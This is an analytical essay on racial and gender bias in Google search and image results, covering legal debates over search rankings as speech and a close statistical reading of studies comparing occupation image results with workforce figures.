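A July 2020 finding suggests that Google's corrections can be narrow. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, entered "Black girls" into Keyword Planner, Google's tool for helping advertisers choose search terms, and got 435 suggestions. Google's filter marked 203 of them (47 per cent) as adult ideas, and many of the other 232 were also pornographic. Most suggestions for Latina and Asian girls, and for boys of the same groups, were pornographic too. "White girls" and "White boys" produced no suggestions.

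By then an ordinary Google search for "black girls" led to non-profit groups such as Black Girls Code, but the old association had survived for eight years in a different product. After The Markup asked for comment, Google removed the terms, and a spokesperson said that a filter had not worked as intended. Google did not explain why there were no suggestions for white children. A plain reflection of the web or of users' searches seems unlikely to have produced that gap, since people surely type those phrases as well. Somebody had probably blocked the white terms, or a filter had caught them and missed the others. The Markup studied an advertising tool, so its figures don't directly measure bias in image results, but they show that Google's systems treated parallel phrases very differently until outsiders noticed.

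### The case for blaming society

Google's defenders have made better arguments than those in its press statements. Sullivan was one of them in 2016, when he was an independent observer who had written about search engines since 1996 and founded the trade site Search Engine Land. According to the conference organiser brightonSEO, he joined Google as its public liaison for search the year after the teenagers controversy. PPC Land (2025) reports that he left that post on 1 August 2025 for internal work in Google's search division.

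In the USA Today story Sullivan, one of Google's best-informed defenders, said that Google was reflecting the web and "the problems of society as a whole". He said that someone who searches for mugshots should get mugshots, and nobody should expect Google to make them look positive. But he said Google could return more positive pictures for a general search such as "black teenagers", and he thought it needed to spend more time balancing fairness against reflecting the web.

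Speaks went further, arguing that the prejudice was in advertising, the media, film and policing, and that anger at Google let those institutions escape blame. He urged people who wanted positive pictures of Black young people to write, search for, read and share them. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, similarly told The Markup that the keyword results were a mirror held up to the internet. She argued that pornography companies had used the phrase "Black girls" more effectively than anyone who wrote for young Black women. She wanted more content from Black-owned businesses, but she also wanted Google to change its tool.

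Noble answered that much of this content already existed. She told The Markup that she had found many kinds of Black community online, and that search engines "didn't quite seem to sync up with that". Comparing the pages in Google's index with those it ranked highly could settle her factual disagreement with Shambo. Speaks's remedy would also require the people harmed by the results to correct them. A group that makes up 13 per cent of the population starts at a disadvantage in a ranking based on popularity.

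Another defence is that algorithms treat publishers fairly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that an algorithm at least applies the same rules to every page, whether or not the rules are good, while a human editor ranking political pages would favour one side and always find an objective-sounding reason for it. This is a serious argument against correcting results by hand, one complaint at a time, but a weaker defence of any particular set of rules. The rule of matching pictures to nearby words applied to every page about hair, yet it still put Black women under "unprofessional" and white women under "professional".

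One argument against altering the results is that it would hide prejudice. Jonathan Bernstein, a regional director of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, said in 2004 that the internet made hatred more visible, which had the advantage of letting people respond to it. An anonymous contributor to a Boing Boing forum thread, *Professional and unprofessional hairstyles are as different as black and white*, asked whether covering up an unpleasant truth about a culture might be worse than revealing it. Alli's video supports this argument, because he would have had nothing to film if Google had already corrected the results.

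But this defence works only if the results are a reasonable guide to the prejudice in question. The hairstyle results were not, because anyone who took them as a record of opinion would have counted people protesting against the prejudice as sharing it. It also matters who is searching, since a campaigner can treat offensive results as evidence of prejudice, but a child who types "black girls" has no reason to see them that way.

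In *I'll stop calling algorithms racist when you stop anthropomorphizing AI* (2016), a post on the data blog Mathbabe, the writer largely agrees with other data scientists that algorithms return what people have fed them, and does not suspect anyone at Google of intending the hairstyle results. The writer still argues that Google should have a team to look for such results and correct them, as a parent corrects a child who has picked up a prejudice elsewhere. The parent did not create the prejudice but is in the best position to deal with it. The fourth step therefore does not follow from the second, because people can be responsible for things they did not make if they distribute them and can change them.

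### Rankings as protected opinion

The third step, that results do not express Google's views, conflicts with what lawyers have argued on the company's behalf. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government control, so a company that wants this protection for its rankings has to show that they are speech. Google commissioned the law professor Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Donald Falk to make that case in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (2012). They compare a search engine to a newspaper that decides which stories go on its front page. They argue that engineers build their judgements about what users will find useful into the algorithms, so the rankings are the company's opinions about what to show.

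*First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* also argues that users assume the engine has judged each link "worthy of presentation", and that Google has never promised to be neutral. The paper notes that its views are not necessarily Google's. In a blog post with the same title, Volokh said he had written the paper as an advocate, not as a disinterested academic.

Google had already won a case on similar grounds. In 2002 it cut the PageRank of Search King, an Oklahoma company, from 8 to 4 on a ten-point scale, and Search King sued. In court, Google did not admit to adjusting the rank by hand, but said that if it had, it would have had a good reason. Grimmelmann compares this with Google's answer to people upset about Jew Watch, which he paraphrases as saying that the computers did it. The court held in 2003 that the rankings were constitutionally protected opinions.

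New York residents who campaigned for democracy in China sued the Chinese search company Baidu for $16 million, saying it deliberately kept their work out of its results in the United States. In *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al*, Judge Furman (2014) of the federal court in New York dismissed the suit. He reasoned that, on the plaintiffs' own account, Baidu was choosing which political ideas to favour, and that the government may not punish a private speaker for such a choice.

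Furman saw a strong argument for protecting search results from most kinds of lawsuit and regulation, but he decided only the case before him. He left open whether some search engines might be neutral carriers of other people's speech, and whether a company could be liable for false statements about how its results work. The first question matters for Google because the Supreme Court had earlier allowed more regulation of cable television, partly on the ground that cable operators merely passed on other people's programmes. A search company that convincingly presents its results as a reflection of the web therefore weakens its claim to an editor's freedom.

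Google's two positions can be reconciled, because "opinion" can mean either a judgement that something is relevant or agreement with what it says. A librarian who hands a historian a Nazi pamphlet has judged it relevant without endorsing it. Google can likewise consider a picture a useful answer to a query without agreeing with what the picture suggests. In that sense the third step still holds, and there is no reason to think that anyone at Google believed Black teenagers were criminals.

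It does not lead to the fourth step, though, because people can still criticise a judgement about relevance. If a newspaper illustrated an article about Black teenagers only with mugshots, readers would blame the editor, even if every photograph came from an outside agency. Volokh and Falk themselves quote the Supreme Court's view that free speech protects choices that are "misguided, or even hurtful". Their argument would keep the government from dictating Google's results, but it would not protect Google from criticism.

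### Conduit, editor and adviser

In *Speech Engines* (2014), Grimmelmann sorts the debate into competing models of what a search engine is. In the conduit model, the engine passively carries websites' speech to users, as a telephone company carries calls. Whoever published an offensive picture is responsible for it, but the engine is expected to be neutral. In the editor model, the engine is a speaker with its own opinions, so it may rank as it likes, and the results are its own work. Google's public statements in 2004 and 2016 fit the conduit model, while the paper it commissioned fits the editor model.

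Grimmelmann thinks both models neglect the person searching, who has a goal and wants help with it. He proposes a third, in which the search engine is an adviser. Users want different things, so there is no single correct ranking for a court to enforce, but an adviser still owes its clients loyalty. In *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), a short summary of the article, he says the test is whether the search company deliberately returns results that it considers less relevant to users than others it knows of. On this view, regulators could act against dishonesty but not merely because they disagree with the results.

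By that test Google probably did nothing unlawful with the teenagers or the hairstyles, since nobody has shown that it was concealing better answers. But the adviser model does explain what went wrong when Noble searched for something to do with the girls. She had an ordinary need, and Google answered as if someone else had asked. An adviser can be careless without being dishonest, and carelessness becomes harder to excuse when a company has heard the same complaint for years.

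The adviser model also has problems. People rely on restaurant reviews and many other recommendations, and it is hard to say which of these should carry a legal duty of loyalty. A more important problem for pictures of people is that the duty is owed only to the person searching. An adviser could have been loyal to everyone who typed "unprofessional hairstyles for work" and still have shown them a photograph of Jereshia Hawk, who was owed no duty because she had not searched for anything.

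## Gender in image results for occupations: the study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson

A year before Alli's two searches, Kay and colleagues studied how often image results depart from reality and whether seeing them changes people's beliefs. Alli's searches could not answer either question. Kay and colleagues used the names of jobs as queries. Jobs suit this kind of research because labour statistics provide a benchmark.

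According to Pacific Standard's *Image Searches Misrepresent Women in the Workplace*, Matthew Kay, then a graduate student at the University of Washington, got the idea for the study while watching research talks and wondering where the speakers got their pictures. If a speaker searches for "CEO" and puts a picture of a man from the results on a slide, the whole audience sees it.

The paper reports two studies of Google's results and two experiments in which people looked at altered results. For all four, the researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks.

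### Counting women and men in 45 jobs

The researchers started from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of 535 occupations. They left out categories that would not work as a single query, such as "Musicians, singers, and related workers", and jobs that people usually describe with gendered words, such as tailor and seamstress. They also reworded some official titles, such as "police and sheriff's patrol officers", which became "police officer", and all three authors had to agree on each change. The final list had 96 occupations, and they downloaded Google's top 100 images for each between 26 and 29 July 2013.

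Three workers labelled each picture, marking whether it showed no people, one person or several, and whether those people were women, men, children or of unknown gender. The labels allowed for only two adult genders, to match the labour statistics. The researchers kept the majority label and discarded pictures without one.

The researchers then dropped more than half of the occupations, leaving 45. For "firefighter", a majority of workers agreed on a label for only 64 per cent of the pictures, because most showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some workers labelled male anyway. "Dishwasher" returned mostly machines, and "baker" returned many people with the surname Baker. Pictures for "hairdresser" usually included a client. The researchers considered asking the workers whether a given person was the hairdresser, but the answers might have depended on who the workers thought looked like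 one.

Dropping so many jobs could have distorted the sample. Kay and colleagues compared the 45 remaining jobs with the full list and found no significant difference in the shares of women or of Asian, Black or Hispanic workers, but a moderate difference can go undetected with only 45 jobs. They also compared only the jobs' workforces, not their image results. The sample leaves out jobs that photographers usually show with clients or in mixed groups, and the balance of women and men in those pictures might be different.

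In nearly half of the 45 jobs, the share of women in the results was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce. The University of Washington's press release lists nurse practitioner, engineer and pharmacist among these. It quotes Kay as saying that he was surprised at "how good the image search results were, just in terms of numbers". The release also gives three jobs where the gap was large:

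| Job | Women in the workforce, 2012 | Women in the image results, 2013 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 27% | 11% | −16 points |
| Author | 56% | 25% | −31 points |
| Telemarketer | 50% | 64% | +14 points |

For some occupations, the share of women in the image results was close to their share of the jobs, but people who cite the study often leave this out. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of AI image generators, cites it and later work as showing that searches for jobs such as "engineer" skew heavily male. The results for "engineer" were mostly male, but so was engineering, where women held about 13 per cent of the jobs.

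The CEO figure attracted most of the press attention, and it depends heavily on who counts as a CEO. The 27 per cent share for women comes from official statistics for 2012. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women in the Labor Force* (2014) puts the number of "chief executives" that year at about 1.5 million, which must include many people running small organisations. The Atlantic's *Be Careful What You Google* pointed out that women led fewer than 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. By that measure, image results with 11 per cent women over-represented women. Either benchmark is defensible, but most people who search for "CEO" probably don't have the head of a small firm in mind.

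The benchmark for authors may have a similar problem. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, looked for the share of women among British authors and found that the official categories also included translators and software developers.

### Exaggeration and under-representation

Kay and colleagues fitted two statistical models to look for a pattern across all 45 jobs. Let *w* be the share of women in the workforce and *s* their share in the image results. Both models use the logit, the logarithm of the odds: logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A job that is 75 per cent male, for example, has odds of three men to one woman.

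Stereotyped model: logit(*s*) = *a* + *b* × *w*

Non-stereotyped model: logit(*s*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*w*)

The stereotyped model produces an S-shaped curve. If the curve is steep enough, the results exaggerate the majority gender's share at both ends. When *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the non-stereotyped model is a straight diagonal, and the results match the workforce.

The stereotyped model fitted the data better, but not by much. Vuong's test, which compares how well two models fit the same data, gave a *z* value of 1.55 and a *p* value of 0.06. If the two models really fitted equally well, chance would produce a difference this large in the stereotyped model's favour about 6 per cent of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. The 0.06 counts differences in one direction only. Counting differences in either direction would give about 0.12. Kay and colleagues claimed only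 "some evidence" of stereotype exaggeration, which seems right.

A better fit for the stereotyped model does not prove that the image results exaggerate, because the non-stereotyped model can produce exaggeration too. If *b* were 1.5, for example, a job with a workforce that was 75 per cent male would have results that were about 84 per cent male. The plot of the 45 jobs is more direct evidence, since Kay, Matuszek and Munson saw an S shape when they compared the points with the diagonal. They described the exaggeration as slight, and the data do not justify a stronger description.

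The evidence that the results under-represented women is firmer. Kay and colleagues set up the stereotyped model so that its intercept describes a job in which exactly half the workers are women. An intercept of zero would mean equal numbers of women and men in the pictures. The estimate was −0.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.07. Converting it from a logarithm back to odds gives:

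e^(−0.26) ≈ 0.77 women for every man

0.77 / (1 + 0.77) ≈ 0.435

An evenly split job would therefore have about 43.5 per cent women in its image results. The paper rounds this to "about 45%", which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The confidence interval runs from 38.9 to 48.2 per cent, so the shortfall could be anywhere from 1.8 to 11.1 percentage points. The non-stereotyped model gave a similar result. *An Image of Society* (2021) put the figure for an evenly split job at 42 per cent, and Pew Research Center (2018) found women under-represented in 57 per cent of the 105 jobs it examined.

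These are averages, and two of the three jobs in the table do not fit them. Telemarketers were evenly split between men and women, but nearly two-thirds of those pictured were women. Women were a majority of working authors but only a quarter of those pictured. This is the reverse of stereotype exaggeration, which would have made women's share higher in the pictures than in the workforce. Perhaps many people still imagine an author as a man, but labour statistics cannot measure that stereotype.

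### How the pictures showed people

Besides counting people, Kay and colleagues looked for bias in how the images portrayed them, such as the costumed models of the "sexy construction worker problem". The university's release illustrated that problem with a search for "female construction worker", which The Atlantic also ran. Adding "female" may bring up more costume pictures than the job title alone, so those screenshots probably exaggerate the problem. But the researchers had first seen it in results for plain job titles.

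For the second study, the researchers took the top eight pictures of women and the top eight of men for each job. In a pilot, they had asked people to describe each person with five adjectives of their own, but this was too hard, so they chose eight adjectives instead: attractive, provocative, sexy, professional, competent, inappropriate, trustworthy and weird. At least three workers rated each picture on a five-point scale for how far they agreed that each word described the person. The researchers then adjusted the ratings for the gender of the rater and of the person in the picture, so that, for example, a tendency among women to rate men as more attractive would not affect the comparison.

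The workers rated people as more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate, the more common their gender was in the job. The evidence for all four differences was very strong (*p* < 0.0001). The workers also rated these people as less provocative, but the evidence for this was weaker (*p* < 0.05). The differences were slight and applied to whichever gender was in the minority, so they could disadvantage a man in a mostly female job as well as a woman on a building site.

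Kay and colleagues could not say why this happened. The pictures of people in the minority may really have been worse, as the costumes suggest. But the workers may also have marked people down for not matching their own idea of the job. A later experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the same photograph under different job titles, since any change in the ratings would come from the raters' expectations.

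### Which pictures people preferred

The third study tested whether people prefer results that fit the stereotype. For each job, the researchers re-ranked Google's results to build up to seven versions of a page of eight pictures. One version showed only men, one showed only women, and one showed four of each. The others matched the gender balance of Google's results or of the workforce, or reversed one of those balances.

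Kay, Matuszek and Munson used a version with six women and two men only if they also had enough pictures for one with six men and two women. Without this rule, mostly male jobs would have had more pages full of men, and pictures of men and women would have had different chances of being selected. Each participant saw only one version for each job, so that they would not notice the manipulation.

Participants chose one picture to illustrate the job in an imaginary business presentation. They then rated how well the whole page matched the search term, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). People also choose pictures for real uses, sometimes carelessly. The paper mentions a publisher that had to recall a mathematics textbook because its cover picture came from a pornographic film.

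People were more likely to choose a picture if the pictured person's gender was common in the job (*p* = 0.025). With eight pictures on a page, a random choice would give each one a 12.5 per cent chance. The paper's coefficients imply that a woman would choose a picture of a man with average ratings about 14 per cent of the time for a job that is 90 per cent male, and about 7 per cent of the time for a job that is 10 per cent male. This estimate allows for the adjective ratings from the second study, so better photographs of the majority gender do not explain it. People also favoured pictures with high ratings for competence and avoided those rated as weird, and the evidence for both effects was stronger than for the effect of gender.

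The ratings of whole pages followed the same pattern (*p* = 0.0017). More women on the page lowered the rating for mostly male jobs and raised it for mostly female ones. According to the coefficients, the effect reverses in a job with about 42 per cent women. That is probably no different from an even split, because Kay and colleagues found that participants did not rate all-male and all-female pages significantly differently for a job with 50 per cent women. Men and women gave similar answers in both tasks.

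The participants showed no general preference for pictures of men. Because clicks can affect ranking, their preferences could push results for mostly male jobs further towards men and results for mostly female jobs further towards women, but would not reduce the number of women across all jobs. Users' preferences could therefore help explain the stereotype exaggeration in the first study, but something else, such as the supply of pictures, must explain the under-representation of women. This assumes that people click on search results much as they choose a picture for a presentation, which the study did not test. Kay, Matuszek and Munson note that some people search for a caricature because they want one.

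### How accurate people already were

The last study tested whether pictures change what people believe about a job. Participants first estimated the percentage of women in various occupations in the United States. To disguise the purpose, the researchers also asked what education each job typically requires, whether it is growing and how prestigious it is. Two weeks later, they invited the same people back, showed them an altered page of eight pictures for each job, and had them choose one for a presentation. On the next page, participants answered the same four questions.

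In the first round of answers, the R² between people's estimates and the official figures was 0.72, so the real share of women in a job accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the estimates. Garnham and colleagues found something similar in Britain. They compared the average estimates from a survey of 281 people with real figures for 205 jobs and other roles, and got a correlation of 0.849, which is also about 0.72 when squared. The two results are not strictly comparable, because averaging over many people cancels out individual mistakes.

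A high R² does not mean that the estimates are correct. Someone whose guesses were always half as far from 50 per cent as the true figures, such as 30 per cent for a job with 10 per cent women and 70 per cent for one with 90 per cent, would still get a perfect score of 1. The British estimates followed a somewhat similar pattern. In a follow-up review, also titled *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, the same group reported that the estimates rose by only 4.8 points for every 10-point rise in the real share of women. For a job with 10 per cent women, people would guess about 29 per cent on average. Some of this comes from the survey, which offered answers in steps of 10, and from official tables that record very small numbers of women or men as zero.

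British people therefore knew which jobs were mostly male but underestimated how male they were. If exaggerated pictures were the main source of their beliefs, people should have overestimated it instead. According to the review, a correlation also cannot show where people's beliefs come from. The same social attitudes could influence both who enters a job and who people think does it.

### What the 7 per cent means

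The study's most quoted result is that image results changed people's estimates by 7 per cent. It comes from this regression equation, with percentages written as fractions, so that 30 per cent is 0.30:

later estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × earlier estimate + 0.070 × share of women shown

The 7 per cent is the last coefficient, 0.070. It means that for every 10 extra percentage points of women on the page, the later estimate rose by 0.7 points. For somebody who first said that 30 per cent of the people in a job were women, the equation gives:

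| Women on the page | Predicted later estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.5% |
| 25% | 33.2% |
| 75% | 36.7% |
| 100% | 38.5% |

Raising the share of women on the page from 25 to 75 per cent raises the predicted estimate by only 3.5 points. Replacing a page of men with a page of women would raise it by 7 points. A participant's earlier estimate had more than eleven times as much weight in the prediction as the pictures.

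In their results section, Kay, Matuszek and Munson write that the pictures determined about 7 per cent of a person's later opinion, and the university's release used similar wording. Many readers have instead understood that skewed pictures moved people's estimates by 7 per cent on average. The wording of the introduction encourages this misreading, since it says that altered results shifted estimates "on average ~7%", a claim The Atlantic repeated. The wording in the results section is closer to the equation but still easy to misunderstand. It does not mean that 7 per cent of people changed their minds, or that the pictures explained 7 per cent of the differences between people's answers.

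Comparing each person's first and second answers would be misleading. The equation predicts that somebody who started at 30 per cent would give a slightly higher answer the second time, even after seeing only men, and that somebody who started at 80 per cent would drop to about 79 per cent, even after seeing only women. Extreme first guesses are partly due to chance, so second guesses tend to be closer to the middle whatever the pictures show. Measuring the effect of the pictures therefore requires comparing people who saw different pages.

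Real image results would usually have a smaller effect than these altered pages. Google's results for "CEO" had 11 per cent women, compared with 27 per cent in the labour statistics. Multiplying that 16-point gap by 0.070 gives a difference of about 1.1 points in a searcher's estimate. For the many jobs whose results were within five points of the labour statistics, the difference would be less than 0.4 points.

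Chance is unlikely to explain the effect (*p* below 0.01), but its size is uncertain. With a standard error of 0.024, the true coefficient is probably between about 0.02 and 0.12, so the change from 25 to 75 per cent women could have an effect of anywhere from 1 to 6 points. Kay and colleagues do not give the number of participants in either experiment, but they put their data and code online.

A bigger limitation is that participants answered the question about women immediately after looking at pictures of people doing the job. Some may have changed their beliefs, but others may have taken the pictures as a hint for a question they were unsure about. The researchers did not check whether the effect lasted until the next day. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory, developed for television, to suggest that repeated exposure could have a larger effect over the years, but they showed participants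 pictures of each job only once. They also tested only American crowd workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, and people who do many online tasks may react differently from a child looking up a job for the first time.

### What the paper offers each side

Defenders of Google can point to the close matches between its results and the workforce, the small effect on people's estimates, and people's higher ratings of stereotypical results. The close matches, however, do not support Google's own claim that its results reflect the web, because Kay and colleagues compared the results with the American workforce. If only 11 per cent of the people in online pictures of CEOs were women, Google's results would have reflected the web accurately and still misrepresented the workforce. For engineers, the results closely matched the workforce, but nobody counted the pictures of engineers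 that Google could have returned.

The paper, published in 2015, did not establish whether web pages or Google's ranking caused the skew. The BBC's *Google Image search for CEO has Barbie as first female result* (2015) reported that Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo also showed only men on their first page for "CEO". That suggests the skew came from the available pictures, although the engines may have used similar ranking methods or relied on one another's results.

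The first woman in Google's results was a Barbie doll in a suit, from an article on the satirical site The Onion that joked about Barbie giving girls "impractical career goals". Photographs of real women who ran companies were certainly available online, so a shortage of pictures cannot explain why a doll came first. The BBC's picture archive, sorted by newest first, showed several photographs of Sarah Casanova, who ran McDonald's in Japan. A news archive is a different collection from the web, so this comparison cannot settle why the doll came first, but it shows how much can depend on what an engine searches and how it orders the results. Google declined to comment.

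Critics of Google can cite the shortage of women, the way the pictures portrayed people in the minority, and experimental evidence that the gender balance of a results page affects what people say about a job. Sean Munson, the third author, considered the experimental evidence decisive. He said in the university's release that one needs to know whether stereotyped results shift people's perceptions "before you can say whether this is a problem". The paper lists options for designers, including keeping the stereotypes, matching the workforce and showing equal numbers, but it does not recommend one.

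The fourth study's test is too narrow to capture the possible effects of the pictures that gave the "sexy construction worker problem" its name. Somebody who sees a model posing on a jackhammer may not change their estimate of how many builders are women, but may take the next woman they meet on a building site less seriously. The study could not have detected that, because participants estimated how many women do a job but did not rate how good those women are at it.

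## Compared with what: later counts of gender, race and portrayal

After 2015, other researchers counted the people in image results for more jobs, more search engines and a wider range of queries. Some found the results badly skewed, while others found them more balanced than real life. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared the images with and how they counted.

### Pew's count of 105 jobs

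In the summer of 2018 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation, repeated the count of occupations on a larger scale. Lam, Broderick and colleagues (2018), in *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, analysed more than 10,000 pictures, taken from Google's top 100 results for each of 105 jobs. They started with official job titles held by at least 100,000 American workers and dropped any that people searched for less often than "childcare worker". Of 239 jobs on the initial list, only 106 returned mostly pictures of somebody doing the job. "Physical therapist" failed this test because most of the pictures showed patients.

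A computer model estimated whether each face belonged to a woman or a man. Women made up 40 per cent of the people in the pictures and 46 per cent of the workers in those jobs. The results under-represented women in 57 per cent of the jobs, over-represented them in 42 per cent, and matched their actual share for "pharmacist". A few jobs accounted for much of the shortfall. In the ten worst cases, women's share of the people pictured averaged 33 percentage points below their share of the workers, compared with 12 points in the other 50 jobs where they were under-represented.

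So far this agrees with the 2015 study. But Lam and colleagues also counted the jobs in which one gender made up at least 80 per cent of the people. In real life 38 per cent of the jobs met that threshold, but only 21 per cent of the searches did. By this measure Google's results were less segregated than American workplaces, which looks like the opposite of stereotype exaggeration.

Women also appeared lower on the page. The first woman came at position 3.7 on average and the first man at 2.0. This difference doesn't by itself show that the ranking pushed women down, because a group with fewer pictures will usually turn up later even in a random order. If two pages each had 100 single-person pictures in random order, with 10 women on one page and 70 on the other, the first woman would appear at position 5.3 on average and the first man at 2.2. That gap is wider than the one Pew found. To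 detect a ranking effect, researchers would have to compare women's positions with what chance would produce given each job's share of women.

### How the two findings fit together

Pew's examples show where the results exaggerated and where they did the reverse.

| Job | Women in the workforce, 2017 | Women in the image results, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| General manager | 34% | 15% |
| Chief executive | 28% | 10% |
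| Announcer | 23% | 12% |
| Truck driver | 6% | 15% |
| Machinist | 5% | 11% |
| Plumber | 2% | 9% |

Google's image results underrepresented women in jobs where they were a sizeable minority, but overrepresented them in jobs with hardly any women.

The S-shaped curve that Kay and colleagues fitted to their own data allows for both. With the intercept they estimated, it is:

logit(share of women in results) = −0.26 + *b* × (share of women in the job − 0.5)

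With a slope *b* of 5, chosen only for illustration, a job with 28 per cent women would have about 20 per cent women in its image results, and a job with 2 per cent would have about 6.5 per cent. The curve never reaches zero, whatever the slope, so it always predicts a few women in the pictures for a job that has none. Image results can therefore exaggerate a job's gender imbalance in the middle of the range and understate it at the ends.

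The curve does not explain the whole drop from 38 to 21 per cent, since a job with 6.5 per cent women in its pictures is still heavily one-sided. Pew's method probably contributed too, because Lam and colleagues counted everyone in a picture. A plumber with a female customer would count as one man and one woman.

Their software also made mistakes, agreeing with human coders on 88 per cent of a sample of 996 search results. If the errors fell equally on women and men, a page showing only men would register as 12 per cent women, and a page registering as 80 per cent male would really be nearly 90 per cent male. The figure for plumbers is lower than 12 per cent, so the error rate must have been smaller for some jobs, but any such errors make one-sided pages look more mixed. It is unclear how much of the difference between 38 and 21 per cent would remain with perfect labelling. The under-representation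 of women is a safer finding, because the same errors would have made the shortfall look smaller than it was.

### Adding race to the count

Pew counted only gender. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reused the 2015 study's list of 96 occupations, collected a new set of the top 100 images for each, and had people label skin tone as well. The results for gender were similar to the earlier ones. However, the paper focuses on the share of images that go against the job's stereotype. That measure counts a man among the nurses the same as a woman among the plumbers, so the average across jobs could be high even if women were scarce overall.

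In *An Image of Society*, Danaë Metaxa and colleagues made the best-known count of race, comparing image results with the American workforce of 2020. For a job in which 22 per cent of workers were people of colour, about their share of the whole workforce, only 16 per cent of the people pictured were. For a job split evenly between men and women, 42 per cent of those pictured were women, from which they concluded that little had improved in half a decade. The older study's pictures dated from 2013, so the period was longer. The new figure is also well inside that study's margin of error, so the two results are consistent.

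Whether women or people of colour were more under-represented in the results depends on how the shortfall is measured. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) summarises the paper as showing that white people were even more over-represented than men. In percentage points the opposite is true, because women fell 8 points short of their expected share and people of colour 6. As a proportion of that share, women fell 16 per cent short (8 out of 50) and people of colour 27 per cent (6 out of 22). The proportional measure seems more useful for comparing groups of different sizes, since a group with an expected share of 6 per cent could be missing from the results entirely and still fall only 6 points short.

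Metaxa and colleagues then showed people search results for an occupation, varying the proportions of women and people of colour in the results, and asked about their impressions of the occupation and their sense of belonging in it. According to Gleason and colleagues, this experiment reproduced the 2015 finding that the pictures shift estimates of who does a job, and the pictures also affected how interested people were in the occupation, how inclusive they thought it was and whether they expected to feel valued there.

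In *Danaë Metaxa* (2021), a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Metaxa says that participants who were women or people of colour were more likely to feel alienated when people like them were under-represented. An average over all participants, like the one in the 2015 experiment, could hide this. If a page of male engineers put off some women but left most men unmoved, the average effect would be small. But participants reported these feelings in an experiment, and years of other influences also shape career choices.

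### The argument over benchmarks

Whether image results show too many or too few women depends on the benchmark. Women were 9 per cent of the people in Pew's plumber results, which is more than four times their share of the trade but 41 points short of an even split.

*Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) uses both benchmarks. It covers four jobs (librarian, nurse, computer programmer and civil engineer) on four online platforms, including Twitter and Wikipedia. The researchers collected the pictures through Bing, restricting each search to one site. This comes closer than most studies to separating the supply of pictures from the ranking, because the same engine searched a different collection each time. But Bing's ranking still determined which pictures were returned, and the researchers couldn't control it. They also counted only the person nearest the centre of each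 picture, whereas Pew's method would count everyone shown.

Each benchmark tests a different claim. Comparing image results with labour statistics shows whether they give an accurate idea of who does a job in one country. Comparing them with an even split shows whether they meet an ideal of equality or, when the query is simply "person", whether they match the population. Testing Google's claim that its results reflect the web would require a third benchmark, the pool of pictures on the web. A finding that image results are biased is therefore incomplete unless it names the benchmark.

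Racial benchmarks also depend on how Hispanic people are counted. The 22 per cent in *An Image of Society* probably leaves out most Hispanic workers, because American labour statistics treat Hispanic origin separately from race and record most Hispanic people as white. The census figures that Gleason and colleagues use list Hispanic people as a separate group, which puts white people at only 58.9 per cent of the population and people of colour at about 41 per cent. Against that benchmark, 16 per cent of the pictures would be a far larger shortfall. The comparison is rough, because one figure describes workers and the other describes the whole population, but the choice of definition clearly affects the shortfall more than a change of a few percentage points in the pictures would.

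A larger share of image results is not always better for a group. Gleason and colleagues describe a study of six search engines that found non-white people over-represented and women under-represented in image results for migrants. If most pictures for "migrant" show non-white people, searchers may come to think of non-white people as foreigners, even if the pictures match the actual share of non-white people among a particular country's migrants.

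Some queries have no population to compare the results with. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) examines image results for artificial intelligence, which has neither race nor gender, and reports that the portrayal was predominantly white on all six search engines studied. Illustrators chose how to depict an imaginary machine, so nobody can defend these images as an accurate picture of a workforce, though they could still accurately reflect what illustrators draw.

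### Who appears as a "person"

If an image search for "engineer" returns a page of men, the results could reflect either the make-up of the profession or a general habit of using men to represent people. Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017), in *Competent Men and Warm Women*, avoided this ambiguity by searching Bing for "person". They requested 1,000 pictures for each of four English-language markets: Britain, the United States, India and South Africa. About 42 per cent of the photographs showed only men or boys, 18 per cent showed only women or girls, and the rest showed mixed groups or were unclear. The gap was wider near the top of the results.

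The researchers declined to name a benchmark, arguing that a general query has no obvious one, and instead said that photographs of men were easier to retrieve. That caution seems unnecessary for "person", since about half of all people are women. It makes more sense for their other queries, which combined "person" with 68 adjectives from research on stereotypes, such as "intelligent" and "emotional", because no census counts how many men and women fit those descriptions.

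Psychologists sort such traits into competence, the ability to carry out one's intentions, and warmth, the friendliness of those intentions. Otterbacher and colleagues used a clustering program to group the adjectives by the gender of the people in the photographs. The program put "competent", "rational" and "ambitious" in a group whose pictures showed men twice as often as women, and "emotional", "sensitive" and "warm" in a group with more women.

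The stereotypes are visible in the results, but the pattern is less neat than the paper's title suggests, and many of the adjectives don't fit it. "Lazy", "gullible" and "conceited" were also in the masculine group, while "self-confident" and "open-minded" were in the feminine one. The warm adjectives "caring", "affectionate" and "supportive" came out neutral. "Creative", "dominant" and "energetic" brought up more women in the American and Indian markets and more men in the British and South African ones.

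The researchers also compared how the photographs showed men and women. Image recognition software tagged each photograph, and a second program picked out tags related to power or sex. For "competent person" in Britain, 71 per cent of the photographs of men had a power tag, compared with 26 per cent of those of women. For plain "person", the figures were 64 and 35 per cent. Power tags were therefore more common for men and less common for women when the search included "competent". Otterbacher and colleagues call this pattern backlash, after the penalties people can suffer for not fitting a stereotype. They found no statistically significant equivalent for men and warm traits.

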